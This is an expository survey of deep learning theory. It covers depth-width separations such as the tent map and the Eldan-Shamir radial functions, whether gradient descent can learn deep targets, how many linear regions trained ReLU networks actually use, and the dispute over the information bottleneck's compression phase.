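The tent map t(x) rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1/2, then falls back to 0 as x goes from 1/2 to 1. If a second copy of the map takes this output as its input, it traces one whole tent as the first output rises and another as that output falls, so t(t(x)) has two peaks and four straight pieces. Each further copy doubles both numbers. A chain of k copies therefore has 2^k pieces but needs only k hidden layers of two units each.

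A single hidden layer gains pieces much more slowly. On a line, each ReLU bends at one point, and between bends the sum of all the units is a straight line. A layer of m units therefore gives at most m + 1 pieces, so matching k copies of the tent map takes at least 2^k − 1 units:

| Copies of the tent map | Units in the deep network | Straight pieces | Minimum units in one hidden layer |
|---|---|---|---|
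| 2 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 10 | 32 | 31 |
| 10 | 20 | 1,024 | 1,023 |
| 20 | 40 | 1,048,576 | 1,048,575 |

The same chain computes the parity of a 1,024-bit string. If s is the number of 1s in the string, applying the tent map ten times to s/1,024 gives 0 when s is even and 1 when s is odd. The chain needs 20 units, while the one-layer zigzag network for parity would need 1,024.

Telgarsky counted how often each function crosses the height 1/2, because an approximation does not have to reproduce every piece. Ten copies of the tent map cross it 1,024 times, which divides the line into 1,025 intervals where the function is alternately below and above 1/2. A network with 100 units in one hidden layer has at most 101 pieces, and each piece can cross 1/2 at most once. Between these crossings, the network's output stays on one side of 1/2 while the target keeps switching. By Telgarsky's bound, the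 output is on the wrong side throughout at least 40 per cent of the intervals. A constant output would be on the wrong side in about half of them.

Adding units to a layer adds linear pieces, while adding layers multiplies them, so m ReLUs spread over l layers can produce at most about (2m/l)^l pieces. Telgarsky's main theorem is that for every k, some ReLU network with about 2k³ layers and 3k³ units computes a function that no ReLU network with at most k layers and 2^k units can match to within an average error of 1/64.

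Few functions have this property. Telgarsky also proved that for most random labellings of roughly k⁹ points, even networks of the larger depth and size get at least a quarter of the points wrong. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes the separation's value as conceptual, because it shows that composition can create structure that shallow networks can reproduce only if they are very large.

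The construction is also sensitive to its weights. Halving the output weights from 2 and −4 to 1 and −2 lowers the tent's peak from 1 to 1/2. Every later copy then leaves its input unchanged, so the chain has two pieces however long it is. *Depth-Width Trade-offs for ReLU Networks via Sharkovsky's Theorem* (2019) points out a similar sensitivity in the curve rx(1 − x), which behaves very differently when applied repeatedly as r changes.

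### One hidden layer or two

In 2016 Eldan and Shamir proved that adding a second hidden layer can exponentially reduce the width a network needs to approximate a function of many inputs. Their target function is radial, meaning that its value depends only on the distance from the origin, and it is made up of many thin shells. According to Safran and Lee (2021), in *Optimization-Based Separations for Neural Networks*, a network with one hidden layer cannot get below a fixed error on this function unless its width grows exponentially with the number of inputs d.

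A network with two hidden layers can approximate such a function easily. The first layer approximates the square of each coordinate, the squares sum to the squared distance from the origin, and the second layer approximates the shells as a function of that distance. With only one hidden layer, the task is harder because each unit varies along a single direction and is constant perpendicular to it, while a radial function varies equally in every direction. In high dimensions, a polynomial number of units covers only a tiny fraction of the possible directions. Eldan and Shamir made this argument precise with Fourier analysis.

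However, their target oscillates faster as the dimension d grows. If we rescale it so that its slope stays bounded inside a ball of radius 1, the theorem rules out only approximations with an error of order 1/d⁵ or smaller. So it was unclear whether the difficulty came from the number of dimensions or from the increasingly fine accuracy required.

*Depth Separations in Neural Networks* (Safran, Reichman and Valiant, 2024) constructs functions of bounded slope on the unit ball that networks with two hidden layers of polynomial size can approximate to any accuracy. A network with one hidden layer cannot get the error below 0.05 unless its width or its weights grow exponentially with the dimension. The assumption that weights are not exponentially large is mild in practice, but nobody knows how to remove it while keeping the data in a bounded region.

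Their proof uses the inner product modulo 2, which takes two bit strings and returns the parity of the number of positions where both have a 1. Circuit theorists had already proved that a small one-hidden-layer circuit of threshold gates cannot compute this function on every input. If a small network were right on most inputs, one could randomise each input in ways that preserve the correct answer and combine the network's outputs. This would give a slightly larger network that is right on every input, contradicting the circuit theorem.

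The separation also depends on the data distribution. Safran and colleagues note that if the inputs are uniform on the cube, one hidden layer of polynomial width can approximate any function of bounded slope to a fixed average accuracy. Their distribution instead puts most of its probability near exponentially many separate points. Radial targets would not have shown a separation, because one hidden layer of polynomial width can approximate them when the slope, the accuracy and the radius of the region are all fixed.

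### Fractal targets and vanishing gradients

*Is Deeper Better only when Shallow is Good?* (Malach and Shalev-Shwartz, 2019) studies whether gradient descent can find functions that need depth. It uses fractals, which have the same self-similar structure as repeated tent maps. The simplest is the Cantor set. We build it by removing the middle third of the interval from 0 to 1, then the middle third of each remaining interval, and so on. After n rounds, 2^n intervals remain, with a total length of (2/3)^n. Positive examples come from inside these intervals and negative examples from the gaps.

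A network of width 10 and depth 2n + 1 can separate the two perfectly. Each block of layers folds the two halves of the set onto each other, so the next block can process both at once. A shallower network of fixed depth needs a width that grows exponentially with n.

A shallower network's accuracy depends on which gaps the negative examples come from. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz describe this with an approximation curve P(j), the accuracy of a classifier that reproduces only the first j rounds of the construction. If most negatives lie in the large, early gaps, P rises quickly and a shallow network does well. Depth separation is strongest under the "fine" distribution, where all the negatives lie in the gaps from the last round, because P stays at 1/2 until the end and shallow networks can hardly beat guessing.

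It also probably makes the gradient zero at the start of training. With random starting weights, the network's output is a piecewise linear function with a limited number of bends. After enough rounds, the total length of the remaining intervals is so small that probably no bend falls inside any of them, and the network is linear on each one. The negatives sit in the middle third of each interval and the positives in the two outer thirds, so both groups have the same average position. A linear function therefore has the same average output on both groups, and so does its derivative with respect to any weight, which means the positive and negative contributions to the gradient cancel exactly.

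For less extreme distributions, every entry of the weight gradient is at most 5(P(n′) − 1/2), where the number of rounds n′ grows only logarithmically with network size. If a shallow network's error is exponentially close to 1/2, P(n′) is too, so the gradient is exponentially small. Even slight noise in the gradient estimates can then mask the gradient.

The theorem's guarantee holds only for extremely fine fractals. For a network of depth 101 and width 100, and a 99 per cent probability of failure, it requires about 50 rounds, when the intervals are around 10⁻²⁴ long. Most of these intervals would be indistinguishable from their neighbours in standard 64-bit arithmetic, so the theorem alone doesn't show that the effect occurs at practical scales.

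Malach and Shalev-Shwartz trained networks on a two-dimensional Cantor set built in five rounds, using 50,000 examples and a million steps of Adam, a refinement of gradient descent. When the negative examples were spread evenly over the rounds, deeper networks did better than shallower ones and used their weights more efficiently. A wide network of depth 5 classified almost every example correctly. As the distribution shifted towards the fine gaps, accuracy dropped sharply, even for the best network of depth 5. The researchers reported the best test accuracy reached during each run, which slightly overstates the successes but doesn't explain the drop.

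The same pattern appeared on two other fractals. On the Sierpinski triangle, the distribution made no difference once the network was wide enough, possibly because that fractal has relatively few pieces after five rounds.

### Weak approximation as a condition for learning

Malach and Shalev-Shwartz conjectured that if shallow networks can do almost no better than guessing on a target function, gradient descent will fail to learn it even with a deep network. *The Connection Between Approximation, Depth Separation and Learnability in Neural Networks* (Malach, Yehudai and colleagues, 2021) proved a version of this for three-layer networks.

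Their condition is weak approximation, measured by the hinge loss. For answers y = ±1, this loss is max(0, 1 − y f(x)), which is 1 for a network that always outputs zero. A family of networks weakly approximates a sequence of targets if its loss is at most 1 − 1/p(n) for some polynomial p, where n measures the difficulty of the target. The improvement over the zero output can therefore be very small, as long as it shrinks no faster than 1/p(n).

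Malach and colleagues proved that if three-layer networks cannot weakly approximate a target, even with a width that grows faster than any polynomial, then gradient descent on a deep network makes almost no progress toward it in polynomially many steps. At a standard random initialization, the derivative of the deep network's output with respect to any one weight is a function of the input with moderate slope, so a three-layer network can approximate it by summing bump functions. If the target correlates with no three-layer network, it correlates with none of these derivatives, so every entry of the gradient is tiny. The weights barely move, and the same reasoning applies at the next step.

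Telgarsky's function falls under this theorem. In the version with outputs of ±1, the target switches sign 2^n − 1 times along one coordinate. For n = 100, a ten-layer network with 100 units per layer and its output rounded to ±1 cannot get the loss below 0.9999. A network of depth n can compute the target exactly, but gradient descent from a standard initialization does not learn it. Rescaling the gradient would not help in practice, because it is virtually zero in finite-precision arithmetic.

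The theorem covers exact gradients, averaged over the whole data distribution, and Malach and colleagues describe how to extend it to gradients with added noise. It does not cover SGD on single examples, and it assumes a fixed number of input dimensions and a smooth activation function. The researchers expect the result to hold for ReLU networks too, but did not prove it.

Weak approximation by a shallow network is necessary under these assumptions but not sufficient. For instance, one hidden layer can compute parities exactly, but statistical query (SQ) learners cannot efficiently learn parities of unknown subsets. Malach and colleagues found a necessary and sufficient condition for SQ learners: a polynomial-size set of fixed features must be able to weakly approximate every function in the class. Neither parities of unknown subsets nor the inner product modulo 2 over unknown positions meets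 this condition. The latter is closely related to the function behind the 2024 separation.

However, Malach and colleagues note that one hidden layer seems able to approximate Eldan and Shamir's radial function weakly, though not accurately, so their theorem does not rule out learning it. This situation is also more plausible for ordinary data, since Malach and Shalev-Shwartz observe that shallow networks often do fairly well on real tasks and deeper ones do better.

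### Learning a ball

Safran and Lee gave what they believe is the first proof that gradient descent can exploit a depth separation. Their target function is a ball indicator, which is 1 if the input lies within distance λ of the origin and 0 otherwise, with λ between 1 and 2. In earlier experiments, Safran and Shamir had found that networks with two hidden layers learn such functions better than networks with one, even when the shallower network has many more weights.

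The network in the proof has a hidden layer of r sigmoid-shaped units, and its output passes through a second non-linearity that cuts off everything below 0 and above 1:

f(x) = clip(w₁ erf(u₁·x + b₁) + … + w_r erf(u_r·x + b_r))

Here erf is the error function, an S-shaped curve. Safran and Lee drew the hidden weights u and b at random and trained only the output weights w, using gradient descent. The clipping turns the weighted sum into a sharp step, so the sum itself can be a fairly smooth function that is high near the origin and low far away. Without the clipping, the hidden layer has to produce the step by itself.

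They proved that gradient descent reaches any desired accuracy with a number of units, examples and steps polynomial in d and in the inverse of the error. They compared this with one-hidden-layer networks on two data distributions. The first often produces very large inputs, and on it a one-hidden-layer network needs exponential width to get the squared error below a constant divided by d⁴, whatever the training method. In the second, each input is the sum of two random unit vectors, and gradient descent on a one-hidden-layer network cannot efficiently get the error below a constant.

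The theorem requires at least 12,000⁴ hidden units, or about 2 × 10¹⁶, although Safran and Lee didn't try to reduce the constants. A more basic limitation is that the hidden layer stays fixed during training. The proof shows that an extra non-linearity can help gradient descent, but it doesn't explain how training builds useful features over several layers.

### Learning a hierarchy one level at a time

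More recent proofs do include learned features. *The Computational Advantage of Depth* (Dandi, Pesce and colleagues, 2025) studies target functions that reduce the input to fewer and fewer numbers. In its main example, the input has d independent Gaussian coordinates. The target projects the input onto about √d unknown directions, applies a cubic polynomial to each projection, sums the results, and passes the scaled sum through tanh.

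They estimated how many examples different methods need. A kernel method only adjusts the coefficients of fixed features. Leaving out constant factors, the estimates are:

| Method | What it learns | Examples needed | For d = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel method | Quadratic part | d² | 1,000,000 |
| Kernel method | Cubic part | d³ | 1,000,000,000 |
| One hidden layer | Directions and a cubic approximation | d^1.5 | 32,000 |
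| One hidden layer | Next term of the target | d³ | 1,000,000,000 |
| Two hidden layers | Whole target | d^1.5 | 32,000 |

With one hidden layer, training can find the √d directions, but the network must then fit the rest of the target as a polynomial in √d variables. Fitting the next term, which has degree six, takes (√d)⁶ = d³ examples. A second hidden layer can learn the sum inside the tanh, which leaves only a function of a single number, and fitting that takes very few examples.

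Dandi and colleagues proved the result for two hidden layers under a modified form of training, in which they trained the layers one after another on fresh data, kept the first-layer weight vectors at length 1, and used a single specially scaled gradient step for the second layer. The figures for one hidden layer come from a heuristic argument. In simulations with ordinary gradient descent applied to one layer at a time, the deeper network began to learn at around d^1.5 examples and then reached a lower error than is possible with one hidden layer. They also trained all the layers together with standard backpropagation and concluded that the same mechanism seems to operate there.

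The proof requires the target to correlate with the sum inside the tanh, and the polynomial to have a quadratic part. With these conditions, the first layer can detect the hidden directions before the later layers have learned anything. Dandi and colleagues give the sign of a product of three such sums, which is a parity of three hidden features, as a target that violates these conditions.

*Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining* (Ren, Dandi et al., 2026) extends this kind of result to many layers. A random hierarchy model starts from a label and replaces it with s symbols, using one of m rules chosen at random. It then replaces each of those symbols in the same way, for L levels in total. The learner has to recover the label from the final string. Earlier researchers had conjectured that a deep network needs about m^L examples and a shallow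 one about m^(s^L). With s = 2, m = 4 and L = 4, the string has 16 symbols, and the conjectured requirements are about 256 examples for a deep network and about 4.3 billion for a shallow one.

The 2026 proof confirms the conjecture for deep networks, up to lower-order factors, but the figure for shallow networks is still supported only by heuristics and experiments. The proof uses a convolutional network with one layer per level. Each layer applies the same weights to every group of s symbols and learns to predict the label from a single group. Groups that come from the same higher-level symbol imply the same label probabilities, so the layer gives them similar outputs, which the next layer can treat as the higher-level symbols. The network never receives the intermediate symbols, but its designer must know s to match its layers to the hierarchy.

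The paper lists three conditions that together make this kind of layer-by-layer learning possible:

- The label correlates with the lower-level parts of the target.
- A lower layer can fit its own part without also fitting some of the higher-level structure.
- Fitting that part produces features that the next layer can use.

In July 2026, Ren, Wang and Lee (2026), in *Algorithmic Separation between Constant-Depth and Logarithmic-Depth Neural Networks*, proved both halves of a separation for networks of growing depth. Their inputs are d bits, written as ±1, where d is a power of two. For eight bits, one of their targets is a weighted sum of these three levels:

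- x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ + x₅x₆ + x₇x₈
- x₁x₂x₃x₄ + x₅x₆x₇x₈
- x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆x₇x₈

The weights give each level an equal share of the target's variance. For large d, a network of constant depth and polynomial width cannot get the root-mean-square error below 1/4 if its activation is smooth, such as tanh, and the norms of its weight matrices grow at most extremely slowly with d. Such a network behaves almost like a low-degree polynomial, so it fails to capture the long products.

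A network with about log₂ d layers can learn the target one level at a time. The first layer tests all products of two bits and keeps those that correlate with the target. Each later layer does the same with products of the features found so far. With 1,024 bits, each layer has about 2.1 million candidates, compared with 2^1,024 possible products overall. The bits can be paired in any order, so the network has to learn the pairings from the data.

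This training procedure is further from ordinary practice than Dandi and colleagues' simulations. Each layer contains every product of up to two available features, and training sets one weight at a time and discards small weights. Ren, Wang and Lee show how to convert the trained network into a more standard one, but say that end-to-end gradient training remains an open problem.

The last of the three levels is the parity of all the bits. If it were the whole target, no product of two bits would correlate with it, so the first layer would keep none of these products and the later layers would have nothing to build on. The network could still express the function, which would be no less deep. Whether training succeeds depends on whether the simpler parts of the target predict the answer well enough to be detected, and whether learning each part makes the next one learnable. Telgarsky's function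 and the fine Cantor distributions lack such simpler parts, so gradient descent has nothing it can learn first.

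## How many linear regions trained networks use

The straight pieces of the repeated tent map are the one-dimensional case of linear regions. A linear region of a ReLU network is a maximal connected part of the input space on which the network computes a single linear function. Theorists count regions to measure expressivity, because a piecewise linear function needs many pieces to follow a complicated curve or boundary. Extra layers can multiply the number of regions, as they do with the tent map. In experiments, though, networks trained from ordinary starting weights have had about as many regions as a shallow network with the same number of units.

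### The largest possible number

A ReLU unit is on for a given input if its output is positive, and off otherwise. The activation pattern is the set of units that are on. The network is linear wherever this pattern stays the same, so a network with N units has at most 2^N linear regions. Neighbouring patterns occasionally produce the same linear function, but for most weights the number of linear regions is close to the number of patterns.

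In a network with two inputs and one hidden layer, each hidden unit switches on or off along a straight line. Since n lines cut a plane into at most 1 + n + n(n − 1)/2 parts, a network with 96 hidden units has at most 4,657 linear regions.

Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues (2014), in *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, showed that further layers can multiply this number by folding the input space. For example, a layer that replaces (x₁, x₂) with (|x₁|, |x₂|) lays the four quadrants of the plane on top of one another. Any boundary that the next layer adds in one quadrant then appears in all four. For d inputs and layers of width n₁ to n_L, each at least d, the maximum number of regions is at least the following, as given in *The Statistical Compass* (2026):

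⌊n₁/d⌋^d × … × ⌊n_(L−1)/d⌋^d × [C(n_L, 0) + … + C(n_L, d)]

Here ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down, and C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j things from n. If we arrange the 96 units in three layers of 32, the first two layers each contribute a factor of 16² = 256 and the last contributes 529, which gives about 35 million regions. Each additional layer of 32 units multiplies that number by another 256.

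The network in this example has only about 2,200 weights, so it cannot shape 35 million regions independently, and most of them are folded copies of one another. The theorem also shows only that this many regions are possible, using hand-set weights. Yet as recently as November 2026, *DL101 The Representation Capability of Neural Network Models* presented the growth in regions as confirming that deep networks are exponentially more expressive than shallow ones with the same number of parameters.

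### Regions at random starting weights

Hanin and Rolnick (2019) proved in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* that, at random initialisation, the expected number of linear regions along a line segment is proportional to the segment's length times the number of units, however the units are divided into layers.

A unit creates a boundary wherever its input crosses the threshold at which it switches on, so it creates many boundaries along a line only if its input rises and falls past that threshold many times. This requires either steep slopes or a threshold placed precisely inside a narrow band, and random weights rarely provide either. On average, a unit in a late layer therefore adds about as many boundaries as one in the first layer. Kogan, Jananthan and Kepner (2025), in *Complexity of One-Dimensional ReLU DNNs*, found that in networks with a single input and very wide layers,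 each unit adds an average of one boundary over the whole line.

A follow-up paper, Hanin and Rolnick's *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (2019), extended the result to d inputs. For N units, with N at least d, the expected number of activation regions per unit of volume in a large enough cube is at most

(T N)^d / d!

where T is a constant. For the whole input space, they use N^d/d! as a rule of thumb. With two inputs and 96 units, this gives 4,608 regions, close to the maximum for one hidden layer and about 7,500 times fewer than the folding construction.

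The theorem has four main assumptions:

- The weights and biases have continuous random distributions, and the biases still do when all the other values are known.
- The slope of each unit's input, as the network's input changes, is bounded on average.
- The biases are not too tightly concentrated around particular values.
- The network does not reuse the same weights in several places, as convolutional networks do.

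The constant T depends on the bounds on slopes and biases. For standard starting weights, the slope bound depends on the sum of 1/width over the layers, which is small in wide networks. In a long chain of narrow layers, such as Telgarsky's, the slope bound can grow exponentially with depth, so the theorem doesn't rule out a large number of regions there. If the number of units, N, is smaller than the number of inputs, the theorem gives a limit of 2^N, which is no better than the general limit.

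To test how fragile the constructions are, Hanin and Rolnick also added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the weights and biases of a sawtooth network like Telgarsky's, and most of the teeth disappeared. Montúfar and colleagues had argued that such constructions are not isolated cases, because every region has some volume and so survives a small enough change in the weights. Both points are correct, because the regions may survive only extremely small changes. Random weights then have a positive but possibly tiny chance of producing as many regions as these constructions do.

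### Counts during training

The theorem also applies to trained weights that meet its conditions, but nobody has proved that slopes and biases stay within the required bounds during training. Hanin and Rolnick therefore counted regions in fully connected networks as they learned to classify handwritten digits from MNIST, reaching 95 to 98 per cent test accuracy. Along lines through the origin and a training image, the number of regions started close to the number of units, N. It dipped early in training and then recovered, staying within a small factor of its starting value throughout. In planes through the origin and two training images, the count started near N²/2 and also changed little.

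MNIST is an easy task that may not need more regions, so Hanin and Rolnick also trained networks to memorise random labels. One test used random points in a plane and a network with three layers of 32 units, as in the example above. The number of regions rose from about 4,608 as the network memorised more points, but only by a small factor. With the largest set of points, training essentially failed. Changing the learning rate did not produce many more regions. Larger starting weights gave more regions at a given accuracy, but poorly scaled weights made high accuracy harder to reach.

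### Harder tasks and fewer regions

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Expressivity Saturation*, studied how the number of regions changes as a task becomes more complex. They first proved that a ReLU network has at most

(n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1) … (n_L + 1)

linear pieces along any line segment, because each layer can cut every existing piece only as finely as a single hidden layer cuts a whole line.

This limits how small a network can be and still match a target with Q pieces. Qi and colleagues trained networks with three layers of equal width, from 2 to 64 units, on such targets, using three random starts for each setting. They counted a run as successful if its error was at most 0.02 everywhere on a fine grid. The table also includes an upper estimate of Q units per layer. This width is enough for any continuous target with Q pieces, because the first layer can make all the bends and the other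 two can pass its outputs on unchanged.

| Pieces in target | Minimum units by the theorem | Enough with hand-set weights | Smallest network that trained successfully |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 12 | 108 |
| 8 | 3 | 24 | 150 |
| 12 | 4 | 36 | 138 |
| 16 | 5 | 48 | 144 |
| 24 | 6 | 72 | None up to 192 |
| 32 | 7 | 96 | None up to 192 |

The theorem's minimum is far too low to predict how many units training needs, partly because it depends only on the number of linear pieces, not on whether the network can put them in the right places. Trained networks needed three to nine times as many units as even the hand-set networks. A longer training run or a looser error limit might narrow this gap.

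In their main experiment, Qi and colleagues trained a network on random points in a square with random labels, and increased the number of points. The network again had three layers of 32 units, and they counted every region inside the square. It had about 1,150 regions before training. After 50,000 passes through the data, it had 2,436 regions with 200 points and 4,229 with 500. With more points the count fell, to 3,152 at 1,000 points, 1,925 at 2,000, 621 at 5,000 and 41 at 10,000. At 5,000 points, changing either the optimiser or the initialisation left more regions than the standard setup, but still fewer than before training. Adding a skip connection did not prevent the decline either.

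Qi and colleagues call this decline expressivity saturation. With 10,000 points, the network also failed to form a useful decision boundary, and the low region count may result from that failure. A network that cannot memorise random labels gets the lowest loss by giving nearly the same probabilities everywhere, which takes few regions. The memorising construction of Zhang and colleagues would need about 20,000 weights for 10,000 points, roughly nine times as many as this network has. The network may therefore have been too small for the task, whatever its theoretical maximum number of regions.

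More complex data can increase the count. On two interlocking half-moons, the same network went from 1,151 to 1,725 regions in 100 passes through the data, and on a five-class problem it went from 1,154 to 2,505. The decline appeared when the network had to fit a growing number of random labels. Qi and colleagues limit their conclusion to small fully connected networks with two or three inputs, where exact counting is feasible.

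### Forcing a network to keep its regions

Milkert, Hyde and Laine (2025), in *Compelling ReLU Networks to Exhibit Exponentially Many Linear Regions at Initialization*, argue that gradient descent struggles to add regions because a tiny change in the weights usually creates no new bend. The gradient therefore gives no indication of how to get one. Their solution is to train a different set of numbers. Each layer computes a triangle like the tent map, but with an adjustable peak at x = a:

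T(x) = x/a for x ≤ a, and (1 − x)/(1 − a) for x ≥ a

Each layer has four units: two form a triangle, one keeps a running sum of the waves from all the layers, and one supplies a shrinking bias. Training moves the triangles' peaks, and a formula converts the peaks into weights. Any peaks strictly between 0 and 1 give 2^d linear pieces after d layers, so no training step can remove these pieces.

The output is this weighted sum:

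F(x) = s₀W₀(x) + s₁W₁(x) + s₂W₂(x) + …

where W_i is the wave after triangles 0 to i. Poorly chosen sizes s_i would make the output a jagged fractal. Milkert and colleagues proved that for the infinite sum to have a continuous slope, the sizes must satisfy s_(i+1) = s_i(1 − a_(i+1))a_(i+2). The peaks then determine the whole curve. If every peak is at 1/2, the curve is a parabola.

The guarantee of 2^d pieces covers only this first phase, called pretraining. The second phase trains the weights directly, starting from a solution that already has the extra pieces.

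They tested networks with five hidden layers on four one-dimensional curves, each convex or concave. The lowest mean squared errors from 30 runs were:

| Target | Standard starting weights | Forced regions |
|---|---|---|
| x³ | 2.11 × 10⁻⁵ | 7.86 × 10⁻⁸ |
| x¹¹ | 2.19 × 10⁻⁵ | 8.86 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Quarter of a sine wave | 4.50 × 10⁻⁵ | 5.06 × 10⁻⁸ |
| tanh(3x) | 5.75 × 10⁻⁵ | 6.82 × 10⁻⁸ |

The improvement ranges from about 25-fold to almost 900-fold. The average errors differ even more, partly because around half of the standard networks collapsed when a whole layer switched off.

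These gains don't depend on an exponential number of pieces. With n equal pieces, the lowest possible mean squared error on x³ is about 1/(60n⁴). The standard network's error therefore corresponds to about five pieces and the new network's to about 21. A single hidden layer with the same 20 units can also make 21 pieces. The error also depends on the shape of the curve. When Milkert and colleagues trained the sizes s_i freely, the network had the same guaranteed number of pieces during pretraining, but its average error on x³ was about 20 times higher.

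The method extends to other functions by combining several of these networks. Combining two reduced the error about 14-fold on x³ − x and about 40-fold on a convex function of two inputs. The advantage mostly disappeared on practical tasks. When predicting concrete strength, a fully connected version had a test loss of 22.3, compared with 21.2 for a standard network. The new method did better only when both networks had to keep most of their connections at zero. In image classifiers for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, it reached about the same final accuracy as standard layers, although it was ahead early in training on ImageNet. Milkert and colleagues suggest that classification may not need such precise boundaries.

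### Whether more regions mean more useful complexity

Serra and Ramalingam (2018), in *Empirical Bounds on Linear Regions of Deep Rectifier Networks*, cite earlier experiments in which the number of linear regions was related to the accuracy of similar networks. Because formulas based on layer sizes give the same bound for every network of the same shape, they developed a way to estimate the number from a network's trained weights.

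Counting linear regions treats a sharp bend and a barely visible one as equal. In *Are All Linear Regions Created Equal?*, Gamba, Chmielewski-Anders and colleagues (2022) compared the count with a measure that reflects the size of the bends. They followed a network's output along a straight path between two inputs and measured the area between this curve and the straight line joining its ends. They trained image networks of increasing width on CIFAR-10 with 20 per cent of the labels corrupted. The density of regions rose steadily with width, but the area rose and then fell, closely following the test error once the networks were large enough to fit the training data. The widest networks had more regions but were smoother, because neighbouring regions computed nearly the same linear function.

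The number of regions a network should have also depends on its target. Kogan and colleagues propose dividing the expected number of regions by the smallest number that can approximate the target to a chosen accuracy. A high ratio means the network has more regions than the task needs.

Depth may still be useful despite the low region counts in trained networks. Hanin and Rolnick suggest that depth may help more by making training easier than by increasing expressivity. A deep network and a shallow one can also have the same number of regions in very different places, and a region count doesn't measure the advantage that Dandi and colleagues found for a second hidden layer.

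## The information bottleneck theory and the disputed compression phase

The number of linear regions describes how finely a network divides up its inputs. Researchers have also tried to characterise trained networks by how much information about the input each layer keeps. According to the information bottleneck theory, training makes the layers discard information that is irrelevant to the answer, and this compression is why networks predict well on new data. The theorems behind the theory are correct, but its claims about training depend on measuring the information each layer keeps, which in an ordinary network is usually either constant or infinite.

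### Mutual information and the bottleneck objective

The entropy of a variable T is the average number of bits it takes to identify its value:

H(T) = −Σ p(t) log₂ p(t)

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A choice among 4,096 equally likely values has an entropy of 12 bits, because 2¹² = 4,096. Mutual information is the number of bits that knowing one variable tells us about another:

I(X;T) = H(T) − H(T|X)

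Here H(T|X) is the uncertainty about T that remains once we know X. The mutual information I(X;T) is zero if X and T are unrelated, and it equals H(T) if X completely determines T, since no uncertainty about T then remains.

Let X be a network's input, Y the correct answer and T the output of a hidden layer. In 1999, Tishby, Pereira and Bialek proposed choosing a representation T that minimises

I(X;T) − β I(T;Y)

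The first term penalises information about the input, and the second rewards information about the answer. The number β sets the balance between them. For example, suppose the input is a random string of 12 bits, the answer is its first bit, and β = 2. Keeping the whole string scores 12 − 2 = 10, while keeping only the first bit scores 1 − 2 = −1, which is better. (The softmax bottleneck in language models is a different thing, a limit on the rank of a matrix.)

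Tishby and Zaslavsky (2015), in *Deep Learning and the Information Bottleneck Principle*, applied this idea to neural networks. Each layer receives only the output of the layer before it, so information about the answer can never increase from one layer to the next:

I(X;Y) ≥ I(T₁;Y) ≥ I(T₂;Y) ≥ …

This is the data processing inequality. It holds for any weights, so once a layer has lost information, later layers cannot recover it from that layer's output, however they are trained.

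Tishby and Zaslavsky also used an existing bound on learning from a finite sample. If T takes K different values, there are c possible answers and the sample has n examples, then the true I(T;Y) can differ from its value on the sample by an amount of order

K c / √n

They replaced K with 2 to the power I(X;T), so the bound grows exponentially with the information the layer keeps. The inputs here are 12 bits long, with two possible answers and 3,277 training examples (80 per cent of all the strings). Ignoring the constant factor, a layer that keeps all 12 bits gives a bound of about 143 bits, which guarantees nothing because a yes-or-no answer contains at most 1 bit. A layer that keeps 2 bits gives a bound of 0.14 bits.

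Tishby and Zaslavsky concluded from this that "compression is thus necessary for generalization". That does not follow, because the bound is an upper limit on the worst-case error, so a large value means only that low error is not guaranteed. Classical capacity bounds also give no guarantee for Zhang and colleagues' image networks, yet those networks predicted well when trained on real labels.

The objective has a further problem on tasks where each input X has exactly one correct answer Y, as in most image benchmarks. I(T;Y) cannot exceed I(X;T) or H(Y), so for every β above 1, the lowest possible score is H(Y) − βH(Y), which is reached when T equals Y. For every β below 1, the best T is a constant. Lowering β on such tasks therefore produces no gradual sequence of representations, although Tishby and Zaslavsky had compared moving up through a network's layers to gradually lowering β.

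### The claim of two training phases

In *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017) tested the theory on a small network with layers of 12, 10, 7, 5, 4, 3 and 2 units. Its activation function was tanh, an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1. The network had to sort the 4,096 possible 12-bit strings, all equally likely as inputs, into two classes.

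To estimate mutual information, they divided each unit's range into 30 equal bins and recorded which bin the output fell into. They plotted each layer as a point on the information plane, which has I(X;T) on the horizontal axis and I(T;Y) on the vertical axis, and tracked these points during training. In a short first phase, called fitting, both quantities rose. In a much longer second phase, called compression, I(X;T) fell while the layers kept their information about the answer.

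Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby made three claims about these phases:

- Deep networks first fit the data and then compress their representations.
- Compression is the reason that deep networks generalise well.
- The randomness of SGD causes the compression.

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby proposed a mechanism for the third claim. Early in training, the gradients from different examples mostly point in similar directions, so the weights move steadily towards lower error. Later, the average gradient becomes smaller than the variation in gradients between examples, and the weights move randomly among settings with low error. In their account, this random movement makes the input as uncertain as possible given the layer's output, which is the same as minimising I(X;T).

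### Constant and infinite information

Once an ordinary network's weights are fixed, the input determines every layer's output, so I(X;T) equals H(T). If a layer maps the 4,096 strings to 4,096 different outputs, I(X;T) is 12 bits, however close together those outputs are.

Almost any weights give different strings different outputs. Two strings get the same output from a tanh unit only if their weighted sums are exactly equal, which has probability zero when the weights are continuous and random. In exact arithmetic, every layer of such a network therefore keeps all 12 bits, and I(T;Y) stays at its maximum because we could work out the input from the layer's output. All the layers are at the same point on the information plane, and they stay there unless training makes a layer give two strings exactly the same output.

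Goldfeld and Polyanskiy (2020), in *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning*, say the data processing inequality illustrates how information dissipates deeper in a network. But the inequality only requires that information not increase, and here it stays the same.

With continuous inputs, I(X;T) is generally infinite, because each time we halve the width of the bins used to record a continuous output, the measured information grows by about 1 bit, without limit. Computers round numbers, which keeps the information finite and can merge a few outputs. For instance, tanh in 32-bit arithmetic rounds to exactly 1 once its input exceeds about 9. But 32-bit numbers are fine enough that most inputs still give different outputs.

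According to *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), Goldfeld and colleagues pointed out that the 2017 plots show I(X;Bin(T)), the information in the binned outputs, rather than I(X;T). The network itself does no binning, so the next layer receives the unbinned numbers.

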